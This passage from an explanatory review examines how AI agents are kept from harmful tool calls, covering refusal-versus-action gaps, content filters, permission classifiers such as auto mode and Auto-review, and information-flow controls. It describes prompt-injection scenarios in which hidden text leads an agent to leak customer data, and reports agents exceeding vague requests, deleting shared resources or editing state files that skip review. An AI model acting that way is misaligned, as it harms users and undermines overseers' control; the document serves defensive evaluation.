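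Blocked calls seem to account for many of the GAP cases. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 cases across the three prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira separately analyzed the two-thirds of runs without blocking and counted 511. That leaves about half of the cases in the one-third of runs where software blocked forbidden calls. The figures of 219 and 211 both include such runs, so they probably overstate how often a model contradicts its own refusal. The problem still occurred in about 6% of the runs without blocking.

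### Does a refusal carry over to tool use?

Two follow-ups from October 2026 avoid some of these problems. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request once in plain chat, once with tools available, and once with tools and added pressure. They then counted how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe call when it had tools:

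| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on those requests, normal prompt | Unsafe call on those requests, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls at more than twice Llama's rate. Command R's rate was low mostly because it rarely used tools. With the normal prompt, it called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

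The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other versions asked the model to use one. Some of the difference could therefore come from the wording, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They inspected the proposed tool calls but did not execute them.

The researchers then compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and a weak signal helped predict unsafe calls in all five. When they restored it to its level in chat, 13% to 34% of unsafe calls became safe in four models, and 90% did in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. Refusal and tool use therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, but a model's refusal signal doesn't fully control what it does.

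*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page from an address in the request. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. This is better evidence of a contradiction than GAP's final replies, because the model had not yet seen the page or received a denial. But the tool could only read, so fetching the page did no damage by itself.

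The team also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools. The effect on later tool use differed by model:

| Model | Result after training on written refusals |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Calls on harmful requests fell by 61.5 points |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | Calls on harmful requests fell by 54.8 points |
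| Llama-3.1-8B | Calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful calls fell, but the model used the tool on only 80.7% of benign requests |
| Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | The models stopped using the tool on benign requests |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The model produced repeated fragments of tool calls |

The three models with clean results still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. So training a model to refuse in text can make its actions safer, though each result comes from a single training run. The other four models may have failed more because of their training recipe than because of any limit on what refusal training can do.

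A model can also give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Before this training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful responses to 67.2% of all the harmful requests, because it often answered from memory. A gateway would have had nothing to block in most of those cases, but a filter on the reply could have caught them.

### From refusals to content filters

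All three studies measure the model's own refusals, not the decisions of an external filter. A model can refuse in text and still make the tool call, but it can't act on a request that a filter has blocked, so a model that often contradicts its refusals may still be safe behind a good input filter.

A result from Nawal and colleagues supports this. They trained simple classifiers to flag requests that would lead to harmful tool calls, using only the text of the request. For six models, the classifiers caught 98.4% to 99.4% of these calls at a 5% false alarm rate. Ordinary traffic would be harder to classify, because the test requests followed a few templates and the benign ones were synthetic. Still, a harmful request from a user is visible in the text before any tool runs.

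Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared checks on text with checks on actions in *RAIL Guard*, using their own company's product. They ran four models on 400 tool-use scenarios. Without a check, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe call. Checking only the text before allowing the call to run reduced that to 8.1%, and checking the proposed call reduced it to 7.7%. Only the second reduction was statistically significant, but the two checks did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.74), so the test doesn't show that checking the call works better. Both checks let most of the unsafe calls through, and a stronger evaluator might have revealed a difference.

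Which check worked better depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the text cut unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking the calls cut them only to 6.8%. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the calls worked better. Verma and colleagues attribute Claude's result to its tendency to make no call when it refuses. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Claude refuses without making a call, there is no unsafe call for the text check to stop.

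In one test, unguarded models refused and made the unsafe call at the same time in only one run in 1,600. This may be because newer models contradict themselves less, but the test also used different scenarios from GAP and a stricter definition of contradiction. The models still made unsafe calls in about a tenth of runs, usually without refusing.

Prompt injection is harder for general content filters than openly harmful requests are. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had guard models judge individual tool calls logged in earlier agent tests. The table compares calls from openly harmful requests with calls from AgentDojo, where the user's task is legitimate and the attack comes through tool results. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy and miss rates.

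| Guard | Miss rate, openly harmful requests | Miss rate, AgentDojo | False alarm rate, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.0% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18.7% | 78.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3.8% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| TS-Guard, the researchers' own model | 3.1% | 10.5% | 7.4% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard were trained to recognize harmful content, but a call that sends an ordinary file to the wrong person contains none. GPT-4o flagged every malicious call, but also most of the legitimate ones. TS-Guard, whose input is all text, did much better after it was trained to judge a proposed call in context, by whether it is connected to an attack in the agent's history.

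A text filter might still stop injections despite these results. Mou and colleagues did not include dedicated injection detectors in this comparison, and Liu found that one such detector caught every injection in a simulated shop.

A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with one check at a time: a filter on the user's request, tool results, call arguments or final reply, or a gateway with written rules. The tests would include openly harmful requests and prompt injections. The tools would need realistic permissions and data the agent can change, so that researchers could count the customer records exposed or payments sent to the wrong account, and the legitimate tasks each check stopped.

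## Who should decide on a tool call: fixed rules, a model or a person?

If an agent's actions need their own check, something has to decide which ones may run. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent proposes to delete a dozen from the company's server, where colleagues use them too. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own incident log.

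A fixed rule is predictable, but it can't determine whether the developer meant only the copies on their laptop. A model judge can compare the call with the request, but it may give a different verdict on the same call next time. The developer knows what they meant and is responsible for the result, but after dozens of prompts they may approve a call without reading it.

### What fixed rules leave out

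Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write there to find how many the product's built-in controls could enforce. A permission pattern can block a particular command or file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, or a rule that one part of a system may read certain data but not change it.

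An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls covered 16.6% of the rules overall and 6.9% of those about authorization and approval. The overall figure is too high, because only about 35% of the matches the classifier reported agreed with human annotators' labels. Other fixed code, such as a search for known secrets, can cover some of the remaining rules, but pattern matching can't determine what the developer meant by "old".

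### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

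Users who tire of permission prompts also turn some or all of them off. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

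### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts. Combining the March design with the current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule normally sends it to the user. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
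2. Read-only actions and most file edits in the project's folder run without review.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

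The classifier receives the user's messages, the project instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's messages or reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. It also doesn't receive tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In the office agent's case, such a classifier wouldn't see the hidden text in the supplier's proposal. It would compare the user's request to summarize the proposal and tell the team with the agent's call to post customers' phone numbers to a public channel.

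If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a classifier without access to tool results can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to the input, the classifier became worse at catching overreaching actions. It missed the fewest when given only tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

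In Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's consent can override a "soft" denial but not a "hard" one. To override a soft denial, the user must name the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data outside the trusted environment.

Both kinds of denial are written in plain language for the classifier to interpret, so even a hard denial depends on a model recognizing the case. The same is true of limits a user sets in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session. The deny rules in step 1 are the only ones here that work like a policy engine, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

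### Judges from Google and OpenAI

Google's semantic governance policies apply a similar idea to company agents in general. The feature is still in preview, though Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) mention monitoring for it as early as August. Google Cloud has the judge compare each proposed call with the user's request and with rules that the company writes in ordinary English. If the call fails either check, a gateway between the agent and its model replaces it with a denial message before the agent receives the call.

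*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. One rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses, however urgent the request or senior the requester. The judge approves an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

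A Google engineer warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and advises companies to run it without enforcement first. The agent's instructions also have to include the facts the judge needs, such as the earnings date. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so a company that uses streaming needs another check for them.

Google also suggests using these policies for spending limits, such as refusing automated refunds above $75. A numeric check in ordinary code, like the one in the refund schema, would enforce such a limit more reliably. Google presents the judge as an addition to access controls. Its overview gives no miss rate or false alarm rate.

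OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. A second model, Auto-review, reviews only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

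OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer normally receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer therefore has evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks, such as where a job name came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

| | Auto mode | Google's policies | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the judge reviews | Those that fixed rules and exemptions leave open | Proposed tool calls, except in streamed responses | Requests to leave the sandbox |
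| Main evidence | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's request, chat history, company rules, list of tools | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and results |
| After a denial | Agent gets the reason; user takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Agent gets a message with the reason | Agent tries a safer route or asks; the turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

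On OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 0.7% figure covers only running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

### Anthropic's figures from March

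Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before relying on it:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the 10,000 calls, the slower check reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

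The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) The sample came from actions that an employee had denied or that were flagged afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped permission checks, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

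### The study of 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic compared the classifier with people who were not necessarily careful. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the classifier the same commands.

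Anthropic published the totals and the number that each side caught alone, and the other counts follow from those:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands and people caught 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because people would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands (about 5%) that the classifier missed.

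These testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Any database they deleted in the test environment wouldn't have been theirs, and they knew they were being evaluated, which may have encouraged them to finish the task. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes this an easier test of the classifier than the 52 overreaching actions from March. Anthropic reported no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, so the results don't show how much legitimate work each would have blocked.

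People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the low catch rate to habitual clicking, which is consistent with the decline. But people missed about 83% even near the start, so fatigue within a session can't be the main cause. Some testers may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that a test environment was safe.

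Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Anthropic's other evidence

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would also lower its percentage without making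 it safer.

Two outside organizations ran tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. On the withheld set alone, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

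Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times per model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test provides more evidence about the effect of OpenAI's reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

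### Why an independent test found 81% misses

By contrast, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorized actions. The evaluation tested the version available around launch, on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that used 128 prompts about four tasks in running software: cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things the action could affect, and how risky the environment was. Claude Code carried out the tasks in auto mode. Claude Opus, with human checks, then judged whether each of the 253 resulting changes was authorized and whether auto mode had handled it correctly.

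Machine Heart gives the overall counts, and the published rates imply how they divide between actions the classifier reviewed and file edits that skipped it:

| | Unauthorized, blocked | Unauthorized, allowed | Authorized, blocked | Authorized, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All changes (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

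The classifier missed 115 of 142 actions (81%), or 64 of 91 (70.3%) without the file edits. Counting the edits explains 11 percentage points of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%, and the choice of actions probably explains most of the rest. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to an employee or a later reviewer. The stress test put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, so an unauthorized deletion could look almost the same as a legitimate one. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic.

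The errors suggest that the classifier reacted more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorized it. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when the request covered the widest range. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8% in the riskier environment. This fits Anthropic's finding that the hard part is judging whether the user consented.

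Anthropic exempts file edits inside the project from the classifier because developers can review and reverse them with version control. But when the expected command-line tool was missing, Claude edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as the command. On the build-file task, auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorized changes. In a real system with working tools, more of these changes might go through the classifier. The exemption matters most where files in the project folder control a live system.

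Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and lengthened the list of things it blocks. The list now includes deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and changing a shared cluster in ways that affect other people's jobs. Both resemble tasks in the stress test, so the 70.3% figure may be out of date. Most edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

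The stress test shows that a low miss rate on obvious overreach can coexist with a very high one on vague requests. Neither 17% nor 81% predicts how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. More than half of the changes in the test were unauthorized, which would be very unusual for most developers.

### When even people disagree

Ji and colleagues did not report how people would have done on the same tasks. A small check in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, suggests that people would have found some of them hard. Three people judged whether 106 proposed changes were authorized. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and that majority matched the benchmark's answer on 72. However, the three were unfamiliar with the tasks, and the person who made a request might judge better because they know what they meant by it.

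The best response to a vague request is often to ask a question before proposing anything, but agents tend not to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents underspecified instructions for running software, and the agents overstepped far more often than they completed the task safely. Auto mode may make this worse because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, which leaves the classifier to infer what the user could easily have told the agent.

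### Dividing the calls

Companies that use auto mode reserve some decisions for fixed rules or people. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes engineers at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who block recursive deletes with fixed rules and let the classifier judge the rest. At Garner Health, a platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, says "you're still responsible for what happens," and he leaves auto mode to check each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

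A fixed rule can stop an agent from erasing a disk, because an agent should never do that, whatever the request. A model can decide the many calls that depend on context and where a wrong decision would do limited damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even after a study in which people missed most of the dangerous commands.

That advice is reasonable only if the person reviews differently from the testers. Fewer prompts should help, and Codex's drop from 720 interruptions to three leaves far more time for each. But the testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which suggests that fewer prompts won't be enough. Asking a question the person can answer may also help. "Delete these 12 branches from the shared server, including four by other people?" gives the developer in the opening example a better chance of noticing the mistake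 than a line of shell code does. None of these studies tested such prompts.

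## Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

Even a careful reviewer can approve a leak if they see only one call at a time. For example, the office agent might read the customer table and then post it to a public channel, and the policy permits both calls.

Better rules for single calls can't fully solve this. Suppose the agent proposes to post "Call Ines Moreau on 555-0142" to the public channel. In one session, Moreau runs the company's press desk, and the employee typed her number into the request. In another, Moreau is a customer, and the agent took her number from the table, following a hidden instruction. The two calls are identical, so a gateway that checks only the call has to allow both or block both. To tell them apart, it needs information about where the number came from.

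### Microsoft's gap and its planned fix

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges this gap in the company's toolkit and gives an example involving a document. An agent finds a confidential HR document through a search tool and summarizes it in a chat message. Policy permits both the search and the message. The toolkit doesn't track which documents influenced the message or enforce any confidentiality labels on them. This leak can be harder to catch than a leaked customer list, because a summary of a planned dismissal may contain no phone number or other pattern for a filter to detect.

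Ordinary access control has the same weakness. As Microsoft points out, a chat token that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document, even though the token's permissions haven't changed.

As stopgaps, Microsoft suggests searching tool arguments for personal data, restricting the domains to which an agent may send data, or capping the number of tool calls. But the office agent's leak takes only two calls and goes to a chat service that the company has approved, so neither a domain list nor a workable cap would stop it. Microsoft also recommends software that labels documents by confidentiality before the agent receives them, which is more promising, provided something checks the labels later.

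In April, Microsoft said that policies for whole sequences of calls were on its roadmap and "not yet available". Rubinlake's assessment, which covers releases up to version 4.1.0, still lists this gap.

The policy layer for version 5.0 is a partial fix. It can compare labels on data with the receiving tool's clearance. But Microsoft designed it to keep no memory between checks, so the application has to track where data came from and supply the labels for each check. If a developer's code doesn't record that the agent has read a confidential document, the check on the chat message has no label to compare. The layer is also unfinished. PyPI, the public repository of Python software, lists *agt-policies* as an alpha release. None of these releases tracks a sequence of calls by itself.

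### Approved destinations and unapproved contents

Singh and Srinivasa measured a related failure in their coding agent's setup, where a mediator outside the sandbox sends any upload whose destination the guard approves. They wrote 11 tasks for a pilot and 30 for a larger test, and ran each task twice under five configurations, for a total of 110 and 300 runs respectively. In the attack tasks, a file or tool result contained an attacker's instruction. A run counted as harmful if a planted secret reached one of two test servers, the agent contacted the unapproved server, or a protected file changed. They checked this using the saved files and the requests the servers received, because a control's own log can record a block even when the data got out another way.

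| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Ordinary runs completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
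| The same, with a simple content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone allowed no observed harm, but every ordinary run that needed the network failed. The mediator made all of those uploads work again but also let secrets out. In the pilot, secrets leaked as often with the guard, sandbox and mediator together as with the guard alone. In the larger test, the sandbox still prevented two changes to protected files that the guard had missed, but the number of runs that leaked a secret stayed at four.

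Approving a destination therefore doesn't mean approving what is sent there. Checking the contents helped, although simple checks missed some disclosures. The user may also miss the leak. In the pilot, all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that did harm, passed the test for the user's own task, so a developer who checked only that the report had arrived would have seen nothing wrong.

These rates may not carry over to real deployments, because the researchers used one locally run open model, Gemma 4, and wrote the tasks and attacks themselves. They didn't adapt the attacks to the defenses. Even with no controls, half of the attack runs in the pilot and two-thirds in the larger test did no harm, so the sandbox's zeros include many attacks that would have failed without it.

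A smaller follow-up replaced the researchers' own guard with SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a model judge. The mediator still delivered an encoded secret in both runs of one attack. The scanner never passed those uploads to the judge.

### Labels that travel with the data

A crude rule about sequences would block everything outgoing once an agent has read something sensitive. Singh and Srinivasa tried this in a separate set of 72 runs, blocking all web requests and shell commands after the agent read a listed file. They observed no harm in the six attack runs with this rule, but it also blocked every legitimate upload that followed such a read, and even shell commands that only encoded a public file. Under the same rule, the office agent could look up one customer and then be unable to send messages to anyone.

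The rule is so blunt because it remembers that the agent read a secret but not which later data came from it. Information-flow control tries to keep track of both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. Software attaches labels to all data that enters the agent. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another records who may read the data.
2. When the agent produces something new, the software gives it the strictest combination of its sources' labels.
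3. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, and the agent produces $y$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n).$$

The result $y$ counts as trusted only if every input does.

Suppose Ana asks the office agent to summarize the supplier's proposal and tell the team. Ana and Ben may see customer records. Dev works in another department and may not, but he reads the public channel. The labels change as the agent works:

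| What the agent has read | Trusted? | Who may read text based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Yes | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| The request and the proposal | No | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| The request, the proposal and the customer table | No | Ana, Ben |

When the agent follows the hidden instruction and proposes to post the customers' details to the public channel, the policy engine finds that Dev isn't allowed to read them. It can then block the post or ask Ana. The main advantage over a content check is that the label depends on where the data came from, not what it looks like, so the result would be the same if the agent had encoded the phone numbers or attached them as "customers.csv".

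Labels can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent reads both messages, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied without approval.

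The disadvantage is that labels can also block harmless actions. If the software keeps one label for everything the agent has read, the agent can't post a summary of the proposal to the public channel after the customer lookup, even if the summary contains no customer data. It could have posted the same summary before the lookup. An agent that knew about the labels could order its steps to avoid such blocks, which Microsoft lists as future work.

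The choice of rule matters as much as the labels. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages first checks whether anything untrusted has influenced the agent. If nothing has, it allows the message. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and, if any of them lack access to the content, asks the user before sending. This stops the supplier's attack, but it would let the agent post the customer table publicly by mistake in a session where it had read only trusted data. A policy that always checked the members' access would catch that mistake but would interrupt users more often.

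### CaMeL and FIDES

Labels can stop a leak after the model has followed a hidden instruction. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to prevent the instruction from changing the agent's plan by separating planning from the handling of untrusted data, such as documents.

The office agent's plan would be to read the proposal, summarize it and post the summary to the team. The hidden sentence could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a customer lookup. CaMeL also attaches permissions to each value, so rules can restrict where it goes. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

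This design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. If Ana tells the agent to "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the right steps depend on the email, and a plan made without reading it can't include them. The agent would have to ask Ana to choose or let untrusted text influence the plan.

FIDES, Microsoft's work on information-flow control for agents, is available in an experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. It addresses an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants, in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could then post the private information as a public comment. With FIDES switched on, reading the issue labels the agent's context untrusted, and reading the private files labels it private. A policy prevents an agent with both labels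 from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption.

Microsoft has also added a security module to its Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents. When a tool returns untrusted text, the module can store it in a variable instead of showing it to the main model. The main model can then send questions about the text to a second, quarantined model. It can also reveal the text, but then its whole context becomes untrusted.

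Microsoft suggests constrained decoding to limit what the quarantined model can pass back. If the question is whether the supplier's price exceeds €10,000 and the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the hidden text could cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the main model, as it could through a free-form summary.

Microsoft says its earlier research showed that information-flow control can reduce the need for human approval. Its description of the Copilot and Agent Framework versions gives no attack success or task completion rates, so it is hard to judge how well those versions work.

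### Tracing what influenced an action

A single label records the combined restrictions on the data but not how the data reached an action. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) keep that history in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an arrow connects it to any later event that it may have influenced. Before an action runs, their software, FORGE, checks the graph against rules written in Datalog, a language for database queries.

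Adapted to the office agent, their example policy looks like this:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a)      :- PublicPost(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the rules track sensitive data in the same way. The last rule blocks a public post that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The office agent's post depends on the supplier's proposal and the customer table, so FORGE would block it.

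Because the rules apply repeatedly, they can follow data through several agents. If one agent reads the customer table, a second turns the first agent's notes into a draft, and a third posts the draft, the graph still connects the post to the table. A gateway that checked only the third agent's call would have no record of the first agent reading the table.

A rule can also require an earlier event. FORGE can block a protected call unless an approval appears in its history. This covers harm caused by a missing step, such as a large refund that no manager approved.

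Stopping other harmful sequences requires a running total. An agent that issues 20 refunds of €500 can stay within the shop's limit on each refund and still pay out €10,000. A daily cap like the one in PolicyLayer's sample policy would help, but a confidentiality label wouldn't, because the refunds need not reveal any confidential data.

Palumbo and colleagues, who developed FORGE, report that in their own comparison on AgentDojo it matched the security of information-flow control while preserving "substantially more task utility". FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it can't determine which of the things an agent read shaped a message. If an agent read the customer table and then wrote a harmless summary of the proposal, the summary would depend on the table under the paper's definition of influence, and the policy above would block it too.

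The formal guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every relevant action and accurate facts about each one. If a background process posts to the chat without going through the monitor, the rules never apply. If someone marks the customer table as public, FORGE will apply its rules correctly and still classify the post as containing no secrets. FORGE can translate plain-English instructions into Datalog, which makes policies easier to write, but it would also enforce any rule it mistranslated.

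### The work of labeling and releasing data

Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but developers still have to set it up for each tool. They must describe the format of the tool's results, write a function that calculates the labels, and write or choose a policy. This work grows with the number of tools, and a change to a tool may require updates to its format description and function.

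Broad labels reduce this work but are less accurate. GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. If an employee copies the supplier's proposal into a private repository, the hidden instruction is labeled trusted too. The company could also rely on the hints that MCP servers provide about their tools, and let a tool run without further checks if it is described as read-only and confined to a closed set of data. But whoever runs the server could describe a tool wrongly, through carelessness or dishonesty, so the company has to trust them.

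Copilot CLI's experimental version still enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server and doesn't support other servers. For the office agent, a developer would have to add labels to both the database and the chat service, because the check on the post depends on who may read the records and who belongs to the channel.

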